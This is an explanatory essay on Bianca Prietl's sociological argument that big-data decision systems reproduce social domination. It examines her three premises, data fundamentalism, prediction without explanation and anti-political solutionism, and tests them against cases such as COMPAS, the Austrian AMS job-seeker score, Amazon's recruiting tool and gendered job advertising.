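# Bianca Prietl on how algorithmic decision systems reproduce social domination

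## Who Bianca Prietl is and what question the work asks

Bianca Prietl, a sociologist of science, technology and gender originally from Austria, is professor of Gender Studies with a focus on digitalization at the University of Basel. Much of her writing since 2019 concerns software used to judge people, such as programs that rank job applicants, rate borrowers or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Researchers and journalists have found that some of these programs treat women, Black people or poor people worse than others. This is usually called algorithmic discrimination. In *Big Data: Inequality by Design?* (2019), Prietl calls it "neither random nor accidental".

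When a discriminating program makes the news, people tend to explain it with words like bias, error or distortion. Prietl objects that this vocabulary leaves in place the old ideal that a system will be objective once its errors are removed. She traces a good part of the discrimination to the assumptions about knowledge that people bring to such systems before anyone has made a mistake. If she is right, a program can run just as its makers intended and still disadvantage people who were already worse off. She presents these assumptions as one source of discrimination "amongst others", which leaves room for faulty data and careless programming. She asks how the assumptions connect with gender and other inequalities.

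### Career and main texts

Prietl studied business administration and sociology in Graz and received her doctorate in 2017 with a dissertation on engineers in renewable energy, according to the University of Basel's announcement of her appointment, *New Professorship for Gender Studies* (2022). She worked as a research assistant in Graz, at RWTH Aachen and at TU Darmstadt, where she was in 2019. By 2021 she was at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and she took up the Basel post on 1 January 2023. Her lecturer's note for *Course 2*, a course on digitalization and gender, also mentions a habilitation at Darmstadt (the second thesis that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of professors). It dealt with power, knowledge and datafication, the conversion of more and more of social life into data. In *Das Geschlecht der Datafizierung*, a 2026 chapter that shows the influence of her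 early work on engineers, Prietl finds that universities now advertise the data scientist as a pioneer and discoverer, in much the same heroic terms that an older literature used for the engineer.

Prietl developed the argument about discrimination in three texts from 2019. The conference paper is the short English version. *Die Versprechen von Big Data im Spiegel feministischer Rationalitätskritik* (roughly "The promises of big data in the mirror of a feminist critique of rationality"), a German article in the journal *GENDER*, makes the same case with more of the theory and more of the history of scientific objectivity. *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme revisited*, published in the journal *feministische studien*, is about decision systems themselves. Its subtitle translates as "How machines can reproduce social relations of domination", and the word "can" commits Prietl to a weaker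 claim than the phrase "inequality by design" might suggest.

Prietl has also written several companion pieces. *The Politics of Datafication*, a German-language paper for a sociology congress, sets out how one might study the power relations around data technologies empirically. In 2021, Prietl and the sociologist Tanja Carstensen published a survey of earlier feminist research. *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind*, from the same year, criticises ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) and argues that the kind of criticism found in them helps to preserve domination. Prietl then studied with Stefanie Raible how data science became a university subject. The publication list on the University of Basel's *Geschlechterforschung (Prietl)* page also includes two works for 2026, an article on masculinity in data science and a chapter with Jutta Weber on knowledge, power and technology,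 using AI as an example.

The central claim has stayed more or less the same throughout. In the lecture slides *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und die Reproduktion von Herrschaftsverhältnissen*, Prietl (2023) again argues that biases are not chance distortions, because they fall on groups who already face exclusion and inequality. She concludes that one should treat algorithmic discrimination as a case of social inequality.

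### Decision systems, big data, domination

In *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme*, the TU Wien researcher Sabine Köszegi defines an algorithmic decision system as one in which algorithms wholly or partly replace human judgement. This includes a system that gives a caseworker a score before she meets a client, even if she is free to ignore it. Prietl mentions such systems chiefly as a means of automating decisions in public administration, and in the 2023 lecture she adds personnel departments. She picks these fields because the judgements made there affect people's chances in life.

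Prietl defines big data only loosely. In the conference paper she describes it as the partly autonomous, algorithmic analysis of very large and mostly unstructured data sets to produce knowledge. Many writers prefer a computer science definition based on three Vs, which are volume (there is a lot of data), velocity (it grows and must be processed fast) and variety (it comes in many kinds). Prietl objects that this definition is imprecise and disputed, and that it emphasizes technical traits at the expense of the social and political side. She declines to separate "real" big data analysis from the ordinary evaluation of large data sets, and takes as her material whatever people say in the name of big data. This choice shapes the rest of her analysis, because the term then covers both a technique and the promises made about it, and she mainly studies the promises.

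Prietl uses "domination", a translation of the German *Herrschaft*, to mean lasting, structured inequalities of power between social groups. These inequalities need no ruler who gives orders, though the English word suggests one. She follows the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault here. Prietl explains that for Foucault, power exists in all relations between people and is not a possession that one person holds and another lacks. Domination results when many such relations, each local and in principle changeable, settle into a stable pattern. On Foucault's view, male domination is the result of unequal dealings between men and women, whereas a familiar explanation treats it as their cause.

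To see how such a pattern lasts, suppose a bank lends according to a score that rewards long, unbroken employment. Women who took years out to raise children score lower, so the bank offers them smaller or more expensive loans. With less money to buy a flat or start a business, they build up less wealth, and they look like weaker borrowers than the men when the bank next updates its records. This can happen without anyone at the bank holding any opinion about women, and the score may even predict repayment rather well. When an existing inequality shapes decisions that then keep it in place, sociologists call this the reproduction of inequality. The example also shows why Prietl is dissatisfied with the language of error, since it is not obvious which step one would correct.

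Social domination can be reproduced even when much else changes. In their survey *Digitalisierung und Geschlecht*, Carstensen and Prietl (2021) describe how the typewriter changed office work. Secretaries had been men in a respected profession, but with the new machine the job lost standing and became women's work. Programming, by contrast, was done mostly by women in the early days, and men took over as its prestige rose. In both cases, the gender of the people doing the job changed, but men's work still ranked above women's.

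Carstensen and Prietl sort more than four decades of such research into three fields: work, technical artefacts, and the politics of the internet. One of their themes is disappointed hope. Some feminists had expected digital technology to attract more women because it is clean, quiet and associated with communication, unlike heavy industrial machinery, but the share of women in computing degrees remains very low. Carstensen and Prietl place Prietl's work on big data in the second field, with studies of whether an artefact can be sexist or racist. This history gives reason to expect the next technology to reproduce old inequalities too, but it cannot show that any particular system does so. The two authors also look for potential for change and do not treat the outcome as settled.

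### The theoretical tools

Prietl starts from science and technology studies, the field that examines how research and machines take shape in society. In that field, the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that artefacts have politics. His best-known example is a group of low road bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built so that buses, and with them poorer and Black New Yorkers, could not pass. Other scholars have since disputed the story, but the thesis does not depend on it. Prietl extends the thesis from machines to the practices by which people produce knowledge, which she holds are also political and never neutral. This premise is so general that an analyst relying on it alone would know to look for politics in a scoring program, but not where to look or whose politics she would find. Prietl takes three further ideas from elsewhere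 to make it more specific.

Prietl takes the idea of situated knowledge from the American theorist Donna Haraway, who began writing about information technology in the 1980s. According to this idea, people always make claims to knowledge from a particular social and bodily position, and instruments for measuring or visualising help shape what they see. Applied to data, this means asking whose position the categories reflect and who benefits when that position is treated as neutral. Prietl also draws on Haraway's account of technoscience, the kind of science to which big data belongs. In technoscience, the borders between research, engineering, business and politics blur, and researchers use trial and error to find solutions that work instead of searching for universal laws.

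Prietl stresses that Haraway neither demonises technology nor claims an innocent standpoint for feminists, and that Haraway thought new technologies could break up old hierarchies as well as entrench them. This matters for the tone of Prietl's own work. In the 2026 chapter she applies the point to herself and disclaims any morally superior position for her analysis.

Prietl takes the link between knowledge and power from Foucault, who held that each society has its own regime of truth, meaning the rules that settle which methods count as ways of finding the truth and who may speak with authority. She treats big data as such a regime and asks who can become a producer of true knowledge, how they can make their claims, and what anyone can then know or not know. She has since gathered some evidence on the first question. She reports that universities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland advertised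 146 professorships in data science between 2015 and 2021, and that by the summer of 2021 they had filled 80 of them, 71 with men. The count shows who holds the positions of authority, but not whether other people in those posts would produce different knowledge.

Prietl uses both Foucault and Haraway without dwelling on how their views of objectivity differ. In her summary, Foucault allows no objective truth, only claims that a society acknowledges as true. That would be awkward for a critic who also wants to say that data analysts misjudge social inequality, because misjudging implies there is something to get right. Haraway is more helpful here because she keeps the word objectivity and ties it to a duty to make one's own position visible, so a claim can be better or worse founded even though it is made from a particular position.

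The remaining tool is intersectionality, the view that gender, class, race, age and other inequalities act together. Prietl insists that no category comes first. Researchers have to find out case by case which ones matter and whether they strengthen or weaken one another. The online platforms for household cleaning that Carstensen and Prietl discuss are an example. Software has taken over the scheduling and supervision that middle managers used to do, while women still do most of the cleaning. The customers are mainly middle-class households, the pay is low, and inequalities of origin also play a role. Comparing only men with women would show only part of this. A decision system might therefore treat women and men alike on average and still disadvantage, say, older migrant women.

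In the congress paper, Prietl admits that Haraway and Foucault leave it vague where the people who build and use the technology stand in society. To address this, she follows the sociologist Tanja Paulitz in using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's notion of a field. A field is a network of positions, each defined by how much money, education, connections or recognition its occupant has, in which people struggle to keep or improve their place. The notion hardly figures in the conference paper and belongs to a programme for later research.

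### What Prietl leaves out

Prietl limits the scope of the 2019 inquiry in footnotes. She sets aside unequal access to digital technology, known among researchers as the digital divide. She also sets aside how data-based systems distribute resources and social positions, which is what most people would take "algorithmic discrimination" to mean. The conference paper does mention discriminatory systems, including Google's job advertisements and risk scores in American courts, but the findings come from other researchers, and Prietl's own contribution is to explain them. She also notes that algorithms and data are distinct and that their relation would need a separate examination.

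Prietl studies discourse, meaning what promoters and critics say about big data. She draws three premises from it: that data mirror reality, that prediction can replace explanation, and that technology can settle social problems without politics. She states explicitly that these claims are not the same as what practitioners do, and that nobody can infer from them how actual systems work. She also cites the finding that real applications often fall well short of the promises.

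Prietl studies the promises because she holds, following Foucault, that the ways of speaking that prevail in a society help create the reality they seem only to describe. In the 2026 chapter, she argues more concretely that ideas about datafication are more than advertising because they influence which technologies people find desirable, which get political and financial support, and which get built. This is plausible for budgets and strategies. It is less clear how far it applies to a single piece of software, whose developers may never have believed that data speak for themselves, and neither the conference paper nor the *GENDER* article includes a study of developers at work.

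At the end of the conference paper, Prietl leaves it to future empirical research to find out whether her "analytical argument" holds across different applications and kinds of data. In the congress paper, she expects uneven and perhaps conflicting shifts, in which data technologies may create new relations of domination, continue old ones, or in some cases reduce them.

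## The argument that big data produces inequality by design

Prietl does not number the steps of her argument, and its English and German versions differ in emphasis. Taken together, the conference paper and the *GENDER* article support this reconstruction:

1. The ways people produce knowledge, and the technical artefacts they use for it, are political and never neutral.
2. Talk about big data rests on three assumptions: data mirror reality and speak for themselves (data fundamentalism), predicting what will happen matters more than explaining why (post-explanatory anticipatory pragmatics), and technology can settle social problems without political debate (anti-political solutionism).
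3. This talk influences which systems people build and how far they trust the results.
4. The society that supplies the data is already unequal.
5. Each of the three assumptions makes people less likely to notice this inequality, or to ask whether it could be otherwise.
6. Therefore, systems that people build on these assumptions tend to carry existing inequalities forward, even when nobody has made a mistake.

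Steps 2 and 5 take up most of both texts. Prietl takes the names of the three assumptions largely from critics of big data and illustrates each assumption with a quotation from an advocate. She doesn't claim that the list is complete, and she doesn't explain in either text how she chose the advocates.

### Data fundamentalism

The term comes from the researcher Kate Crawford. Prietl uses it for two beliefs. The first is that data represent reality directly, so people need only collect and evaluate them. The second is that knowledge is objective when no human subject has interfered with it. Her examples of advocates are Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who wrote a 2013 book on big data. They wrote that analysts used to test a few hypotheses fixed in advance, but that "when we let the data speak" they find connections nobody had thought of.

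To show where this ideal comes from, Prietl turns to the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. In the eighteenth century, people considered good judgement one of a scientist's qualifications, and people of high rank vouched for experiments with their names. During the nineteenth century, scientists came to see personal judgement as a source of distortion. They wanted nature to speak for itself and took the machine as their model of the disciplined observer. Daston and Galison call this "mechanical objectivity". Numbers gained prestige along with the new instruments, because people can pass a number on without mentioning who produced it or where. Prietl uses this history to argue against those who celebrate big data as a break with the past, since the ambition to let the data speak dates from the nineteenth century.

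She rejects the ambition because people make data by classifying things. Before a statistician can count the unemployed, someone has to decide whether the term includes a mother who wants a job but cannot start until she finds a nursery place. Every data set depends on many such decisions about what to include and what to treat as comparable. In the congress paper, Prietl also cites the finding that even very large digital data sets tend to under-represent older and poorer people, women, and people from rural regions.

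Prietl sees two ways in which data fundamentalism leads to inequality. First, it restricts who counts as able to know things. Feminist theorists have argued that the detached, bodiless knower of modern science was imagined as a Western man and defined against women and people of colour, who were associated with emotion and the body. Second, parts of life that are hard to put into numbers drop out of view. Renyi Hong's 2016 study of human resources departments, as Prietl reports it, illustrates both. Hong found that women were doubly marginalised as big data methods gained ground in the profession. People associate programming and analysis with men, which puts women in the profession at a disadvantage, and the demand for "hard numbers" leads managers to neglect emotional work, which is hard to measure and mostly done by women. The study is good evidence about status within an occupation, but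 it supports the argument about decision systems only indirectly because it does not concern the people whom a program scores.

Data can be made by people and still be correct. An unemployment rate depends on how unemployment is defined, but it may still correctly show that more women than men are out of work. Prietl herself needs such figures when she cites the share of women in a profession. She could reply with Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, which holds that a figure is better founded when its makers disclose their position and definitions. Her criticism would then apply only to people who forget or hide the definitions, and it is unclear how many analysts do.

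Some clearly do not. *Cancer research in the era of next-generation sequencing and big data* (2015) calls the hope that algorithms will more or less automatically extract important information "not well-founded", because a computer recognises only correlations, while importance depends on context. Brandt (2022), in *Sociologica*, links the thinking behind data science to pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition of John Dewey. He reads pragmatism as an approach to research that allows for novel observations. On this reading, an analyst can explore data without a fixed hypothesis and without believing that the data mirror the world.

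Prietl notices something similar in the *GENDER* article, where she finds it surprising that big data is presented as truth when fields such as robotics and neuroscience gave up on neutrality long ago. She explains this as a strategy for winning authority for a new technology. This changes the premise a good deal, since data fundamentalism could then be something promoters tell outsiders but analysts do not believe. The harm would come more from caseworkers who trust the score too much than from naive programmers.

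### Post-explanatory anticipatory pragmatics

This name joins two ideas. Mark Andrejevic used "post-explanatory pragmatics" for the habit of preferring correlation and prediction to understanding, and Vincanne Adams, Michelle Murphy and Adele Clarke described a "regime of anticipation" in which people act now on what will probably happen later. Prietl's main example of an advocate of this thinking is Chris Anderson, who proclaimed "the end of theory" in 2008, when he was editor of the magazine *WIRED*. "Who knows why people do what they do?" he asked. The point, he said, was that they do it and we can measure it. In the German article Prietl also quotes Alex Pentland of MIT, who hoped that predicting human behaviour would help to prevent market crashes, ethnic violence and corruption.

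She associates this premise with regression analysis. An analyst uses past records to estimate how an outcome varies with other recorded traits, then applies the resulting formula to new cases. Suppose a university finds that 80 per cent of students whose parents have degrees finish their course, against 60 per cent of the others, and gives its scholarships to the applicants with the best predicted chances. The predictions may be accurate, but if the others drop out because they have to work in the evenings, the money goes to the students who need it least, and next year's records show the same gap. If the university had asked why those students drop out, it might have spent the money differently.

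Prietl finds this pattern in job advertising and in criminal risk scores. Analysts who stop at the correlation easily mistake the result of an inequality for a fact about the people themselves, and decisions based on that supposed fact then help to preserve the inequality. Prietl says the method has a "conservative tendency", meaning that it conserves social structures.

Prietl also reports a point in the method's favour from Geoffrey Bowker, who observed that an analyst who searches for patterns in behaviour need not begin with stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more social, and could therefore find connections that cut across them. Prietl grants this in principle but argues, also drawing on Bowker, that the advantage quickly becomes a disadvantage when nobody tries to understand the patterns. Social categories have consequences in the world whether or not the analyst enters them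 as variables. For example, if the university deleted the parents' education from its records, the applicant's school might well predict much the same thing.

I think a defender of prediction would say the more serious difficulty is that the harm in such cases comes from what an institution does with a forecast.

The same university could give its scholarships to the applicants with the worst predicted chances, which would help close the gap. Medicine often uses predictions this way. In *From Scale to Situated* (2026), a health researcher describes how doctors and hospitals use risk calculators for diabetes and heart disease to offer prevention to people at high risk, so that the predicted disease does not develop.

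Prietl could reply that without an explanation nobody knows which help will work, and health researchers would agree with her. According to *Big Data and the Study of Social Inequalities in Health* (2018), intervening on a factor without knowing whether it is a cause is "likely to be a pointless exercise". The article also rejects the end of theory and argues that causal inference must remain central. Yet it acknowledges that analysts use big data largely for correlation and prediction, and that businesses may find causal questions neither useful nor profitable. The premise therefore seems to describe advertisers better than epidemiologists.

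Using regression does not commit anyone to giving up explanation either. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box* (2024) distinguishes predictive modelling from descriptive modelling, in which statisticians use regression to estimate how each variable relates to the outcome. According to the article, even investigators who mainly want predictions generally care how a model arrives at them. Prietl admits that her account of regression is extremely abbreviated. Still, the usual check of trying a predictive model on new cases does not remove her worry, because if those cases come from the same unequal society, the model passes by repeating the old pattern.

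Prietl adds three reasons why people find such results hard to contest:

- Data carry symbolic authority, so an objector needs either data of her own, which cost money, or a well-founded criticism of the existing data, which requires access to how the analysts produced them.
- The analysts often give no reasons for a decision that an objector could dispute, and sometimes have not looked for any.
- Where a machine decides, there is no person to whom one could address an objection. Prietl cites Lawrence Lessig's dictum that "code is law".

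The second reason may be more fundamental than Prietl suggests. The philosopher Boge argues that it can remain unclear what information AI systems have extracted from the data, so even full access to the program might not supply a reason for its decision. The third reason is weaker because it applies only when a program decides alone. If a caseworker receives the score, people can still complain to her, even if she can explain little.

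### Anti-political solutionism

Prietl takes the concept of solutionism from Evgeny Morozov and from Oliver Nachtwey and Timo Seidl. Solutionists see the world as full of bugs that need fixing. They believe that any problem, including a social one, breaks down into smaller problems that each have a technical solution. This attitude becomes anti-political when people combine it with a deep distrust of established politics. Nachtwey and Seidl found that some solutionists regard democracy as an "outdated technology" (translated).

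Prietl traces this outlook to the "Californian ideology", the name Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron gave in 1996 to the mix of hippie anarchism and economic liberalism they found in Silicon Valley. Its believers expected networks to create a virtual agora where everyone could speak freely and as equals. They wanted to remove institutions, such as bureaucracy, that they thought held people back, and to reward merit alone. Prietl quotes a recent example from Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 open letter, in which he promised that Facebook would help build "a global community that works for all of us".

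Inequality enters through merit, because a contest that rewards only results favours people who started with better schools and more money, and makes their success look deserved. Prietl cites research by Rolf Becker and Andreas Hadjar showing that the ideal of meritocracy stabilises inequality for this reason. She then asks why the promoters of big data do not see the problem. Following Barbrook and Cameron, she suggests it may be because they belong to a well-educated, mostly white "virtual class" that rarely experiences racism or poverty. She adds that big data makes male-dominated occupations more important. People in this position risk assuming that everyone sees things as they do.

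This premise has the weakest support in the 2019 texts. The passage Prietl quotes from Zuckerberg's letter is about connecting people, not scoring them. A court or an employment office may buy a scoring program to save money or clear a backlog, without believing that technology can replace politics. The developers' privileged social position also doesn't determine what they can see. Many of the critics Prietl cites are well-educated academics themselves, and they noticed the inequality. Prietl allows for this by offering the explanation only as a possibility.

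### What "by design" means

Prietl argues that big data technologies reproduce inequalities through their "epistemological and methodological design", meaning the assumptions about knowledge behind them and the methods that follow from those assumptions. She does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Steps at a library entrance keep wheelchair users out whether or not the architect thought about them, and repairing a cracked step does not let them in. Prietl's case is harder to make because the assumptions behind a scoring program have to be inferred, whereas anyone can see the steps.

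Prietl makes the claim with varying strength. The title of the conference paper ends in a question mark, and the abstract calls the assumptions a cause "amongst others". But in the discussion she writes that the biases are "less the result of random distortions or errors than the systematic consequence" of big data's foundations. This ranks the causes, but neither text offers evidence of how much each contributes. In the conclusion of the German article, she makes the slightly different claim that discrimination stems from a lack of reflection on power and domination within these foundations. That lack can be remedied, which fits the end of the article, where she writes that big data might still become a "torchbearer of reason" (translated) if its promoters faced up to their own social position.

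The inference from the three assumptions to discrimination also has a gap. A statistician might hold none of them. She might know how people made her data, look for causes and welcome political debate about her work. If her employer still wants a score that predicts income, and women in that society earn less, the score will rank women lower. Step 4, the inequality already present in society, is enough to produce this result, so the three assumptions are not necessary for discrimination. They may better explain why so few people notice or object to it, and the German wording comes close to saying this.

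The 2019 texts test step 3, the link from talk to practice, the least. Studies of people at work suggest that this link is loose. Kozlowska (2021), in *Cold Hard Data*, summarises research by Gina Neff and colleagues, who joined university data science teams as participant observers to see how they deal with ethical and social problems. Gamerdinger, in *Moral Authority Over Risk Classifications*, compared actuaries and data scientists in life insurance and found that both justify their classifications with utilitarian ideas of fairness, which vary with the market and the professional culture, rather than by appeal to the data alone. This counts against seeing practitioners as naive believers, but it does not show that their systems treat people more equally, because a professional can have a considered view of fairness and still sort people in ways that harm the worst off.

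The empirical research that Prietl calls for could compare teams that use similar data but differ in how far they accept the three assumptions. If their systems discriminated to the same degree, the assumptions would matter less than she supposes.

### How the later texts change the premises

Weber and Prietl (2021), in *AI in the age of technoscience*, extend the approach from big data to AI. They compare the premises of three kinds of AI that have dominated its history: symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules; connectionist AI, which uses artificial neural networks; and data-driven AI. They want the comparison to prepare the ground for alternative technologies. It makes the assumptions seem less inevitable in computing, since developers have worked from different ones before.

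Prietl then studied practitioners more directly. In *Claiming Universal Epistemic Authority*, Prietl and Raible (2023) interviewed data science scholars in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and identified five ways they distinguish their field from others while claiming authority on every subject. Such interviews show how scholars present their discipline, but not how they build systems.

In *Das Geschlecht der Datafizierung*, Prietl uses 19 such interviews, together with descriptions of all 92 data science degree programmes that existed in the three countries in the summer of 2021. She also draws on 16 sets of AI ethics guidelines. She now asks why calls for more datafication continue despite so much criticism, where in 2019 she asked why systems discriminate. Her three headings have changed too:

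| 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data fundamentalism | Data solutionism: data hold hidden knowledge, and extracting it is the key to solving problems of every kind |
| Post-explanatory anticipatory pragmatics | Individualism: people judge technologies, developers and users in isolation from social relations |
| Anti-political solutionism | White, male-coded images of technology, such as the data scientist as pioneer |

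The rows do not match one to one. Data solutionism combines the first and third premises of 2019, and the evidence for it is better than Zuckerberg's letter. One degree programme advertises the "enormous potential for information" (translated) in the flood of data, and a professor recalls using mobile phone movements to calculate how the coronavirus was spreading. The professor's example also shows that the belief is sometimes correct. The preference for prediction over explanation no longer has its own heading, and Anderson's remark now appears as an example of how data scientists set themselves apart from supposedly unworldly academics.

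According to the chapter, most data sets record gender only as male or female, so they misclassify non-binary and trans people or leave them out. Prietl cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners that regularly flag trans people as security risks because their bodies do not match the scanners' norms for men and women.

The largest revision concerns what data can do for people at the bottom of a hierarchy. Drawing on Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism*, Prietl describes how María Salguero documents killings of women in Mexico that the authorities do not record, which creates a basis for public debate about violence against women. Prietl recommends that feminists use the symbolic authority of data in this way. In 2019 she had listed the same authority among the reasons people struggle to contest a program's results. If Salguero can use it to challenge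 the authorities, the conserving tendency that Prietl attributes to data must depend heavily on who collects them and for what purpose.

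## How the cases show inequality being carried forward

In their survey, Carstensen and Prietl cite the *feministische studien* article, together with Weber and Prietl's chapter, on the danger that people mistake existing inequalities for plain truth. Prietl cites the article again in the 2026 chapter, on the harm data technologies can do when they extend historical inequalities.

Showing that a particular case carries inequality forward requires evidence of an unequal result, an older cause, and later effects. In the best-known cases, researchers and journalists have documented the unequal results well and the causes less well, but have hardly measured the later effects.

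### A score that never records race

Suppose a court uses a program to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and it flags all unemployed defendants, and no others, as high risk. The court applies it to 1,000 defendants from each of two racial groups. Unemployment is 30 per cent in group A and 15 per cent in group B because employers prefer members of group B. In both groups, 40 per cent of the unemployed and 20 per cent of everyone else reoffend.

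| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a flag | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 120 (40%) | 60 (40%) |
| Of these, people who do not reoffend | 180 | 90 |
| All people who do not reoffend, with or without a flag | 740 | 770 |
| Share of these with a wrong flag | 24% | 12% |

A flag is right 40 per cent of the time in both groups, yet a member of group A who stays out of trouble is twice as likely to get one as a member of the other group who does the same. Group A makes up half of the defendants but two thirds of the people with flags. The program has no record of race, but it does record unemployment, which works as a proxy because it carries information about race. An analyst who checked the formula for racial bias would find none, because race adds nothing to the prediction once she knows who has a job.

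Now suppose the court detains everyone with a flag, and one in ten of them would otherwise have found work in that time. Thirty people in group A and fifteen in group B miss out on a job. This creates a feedback loop, because unemployment stays at 30 and 15 per cent instead of falling to 27 and 13.5, and next year's data support the same score.

The 270 wrong flags are errors in the ordinary sense, but they do not come from a faulty part that someone could repair. Employment is the only information the program uses, so it could not make predictions if the court stopped using employment.

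### Risk scores in Florida

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported a similar pattern in COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did face new charges, 28 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent of white people had received a low score. The COMPAS questionnaire includes no question about race, but it does include questions such as whether a parent has ever been in prison.

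Prietl correctly writes that such tools "systematically attest African Americans a higher risk" than white Americans. In ProPublica's data, about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended by this measure, so even a perfect forecast would have given Black defendants higher scores on average. Prietl leaves out the most important part of ProPublica's finding, which concerns mistaken forecasts. The journalists also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record.

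The developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong numbers. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so such a score indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Overall, COMPAS's predictions were right for about 64 per cent of Black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants, a small difference compared with the gap in how often each group was wrongly flagged.

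Both sides had their arithmetic right. Zweig and Krafft, in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, show that two measures of fairness can each be logical and still be impossible to satisfy together. The following identity shows why the two sides could disagree over the same data:

wrong-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a program's flags are equally accurate for both but sometimes wrong, the program cannot catch the same share of reoffenders in each group and also wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders. In the invented example, 26 per cent of group A and 23 per cent of group B reoffend. Most of the gap in wrong-flag rates arises because the program catches 46 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and only 26 per cent in group B.

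Northpointe's defence fits Prietl's account of prediction without explanation, since it shows that the scores predict about equally well for Black and white defendants but does not explain why more Black defendants return to court. However, the data record charges, and not every crime leads to one. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the same behaviour produces more charges there, and the records exaggerate the difference between the groups. A better measure of offending would reduce this error in the data. ProPublica's figures cannot separate the error from a real difference in offending that stems from poverty or exclusion. They also do not show whether high scores made later offences more likely, so the feedback loop remains a conjecture here.

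### Job seekers in Austria

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, planned to use software that sorts unemployed people into groups with good, middling and poor prospects of finding work (Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann 2018, *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?*). From 2020, the AMS wanted to concentrate its resources on the middle group, where it expected them to have the most effect. People in the top group had at least a 66 per cent chance of three months' work within the next seven months, while those in the bottom group had less than a 25 per cent chance of six months' work within two years.

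Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed the developers' published documents on the system, known as AMAS. An example model in these documents subtracts 0.14 for being a woman and another 0.15 for having to care for someone, which it counts only for women. The model adds up these numbers on a logarithmic scale of odds. If it gave a man under thirty a 50 per cent chance of finding work, it would give a woman with otherwise identical data about 47 per cent, or 43 per cent if she had caring duties. It subtracts 0.70 for being over fifty, so a woman of that age with caring duties would be at 27 per cent. Gress, writing in the weekly *Jungle World*, points out that the program also gives lower ratings to job seekers from outside the European Union.

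The AMS defended the model as reflecting the labour market, where women with children do find work less often. This defence is close to what Prietl criticises. The model uses gender openly rather than through a hidden proxy, and the deduction may be a good estimate of how employers behave. Judging a person by the average of her group is known as statistical discrimination. Orwat's *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study for Germany's anti-discrimination agency, covers this practice. More accurate data would not remove the deduction and might increase it.

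Still, a lower score did not necessarily hurt women. A woman who dropped from the top group to the middle one would have received more support, while one who dropped from the middle to the bottom would have lost access to expensive courses. The effect on women as a whole depended on how many were close to each threshold and on what the AMS offered each group. Allhutter and colleagues attribute the design largely to austerity, the pressure to spend less on people who seemed unlikely to find work. This differs from Prietl's explanation, which focuses on assumptions about knowledge, although a numerical score probably made the cuts easier to justify.

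The AMS let caseworkers overrule the program, and lawyers have argued about how much this matters. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower court. It held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the caseworker's choice depends decisively on it. By then the AMS had still not put the program into regular operation, so nobody can measure the effect it would have had on women's employment.

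### Amazon's recruiting program

The evidence on Amazon is an October 2018 Reuters report, which relied on five unnamed people who knew the project. Amazon's engineers had built a program that rated applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them by men. The program marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers neutralised these terms but could not rule out that the program would penalise others. Amazon dropped the project by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Nobody outside the company has published a test of it, so there are no rates to compare with those for COMPAS.

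Prietl (2024), in *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?*, reports the usual explanation that most successful applications in the training data came from men because the industry employs mostly men. On this account, the program recognised the pattern "technically correctly" (translated) and applied it to new applicants.

This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires 80 men and 20 women. Most successful applicants are men, but one in ten succeeds in either group, so a program that compares successful with unsuccessful applicants would not learn to rate women lower. It would learn to rate men higher if the company had hired women at a lower rate, and Prietl's description would then fit well. It might also do so if the engineers had trained it to look for résumés that resembled those of earlier applicants, because words typical of women would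 be rare and would count against them. The program would then have treated what is common as what is good, and "error" seems a fair word for that. Reuters does not give enough detail to tell which of these happened. It does report that the program often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, which makes it harder to call the result technically correct.

### Advertisements for well-paid jobs

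Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta (2015) tested Google's advertising with automated browsers. They set half of 1,000 browser profiles to male and half to female, had them all visit websites about jobs, and recorded the advertisements they received on a news site. An advertisement for a coaching service for executive positions paying over 200,000 dollars appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The profiles differed only in the stated gender, so this setting caused the difference. The researchers could not tell how it did so, or whether Google, the advertiser or competing advertisers were responsible.

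The case is Prietl's main illustration of the loop. If Google's program found that few women hold leading positions and chose its audience accordingly, women would get less encouragement to pursue such careers, which would confirm the original pattern. She admits that this "can only be assumed", since Google does not disclose how its algorithms work.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) found another way such a gap can arise. They placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and asked for it to reach men and women alike. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so the program was not responding to a lack of interest among women. Advertisers pay more to reach younger women, so a program that buys the cheapest views for a fixed budget shows the advertisement to more men.

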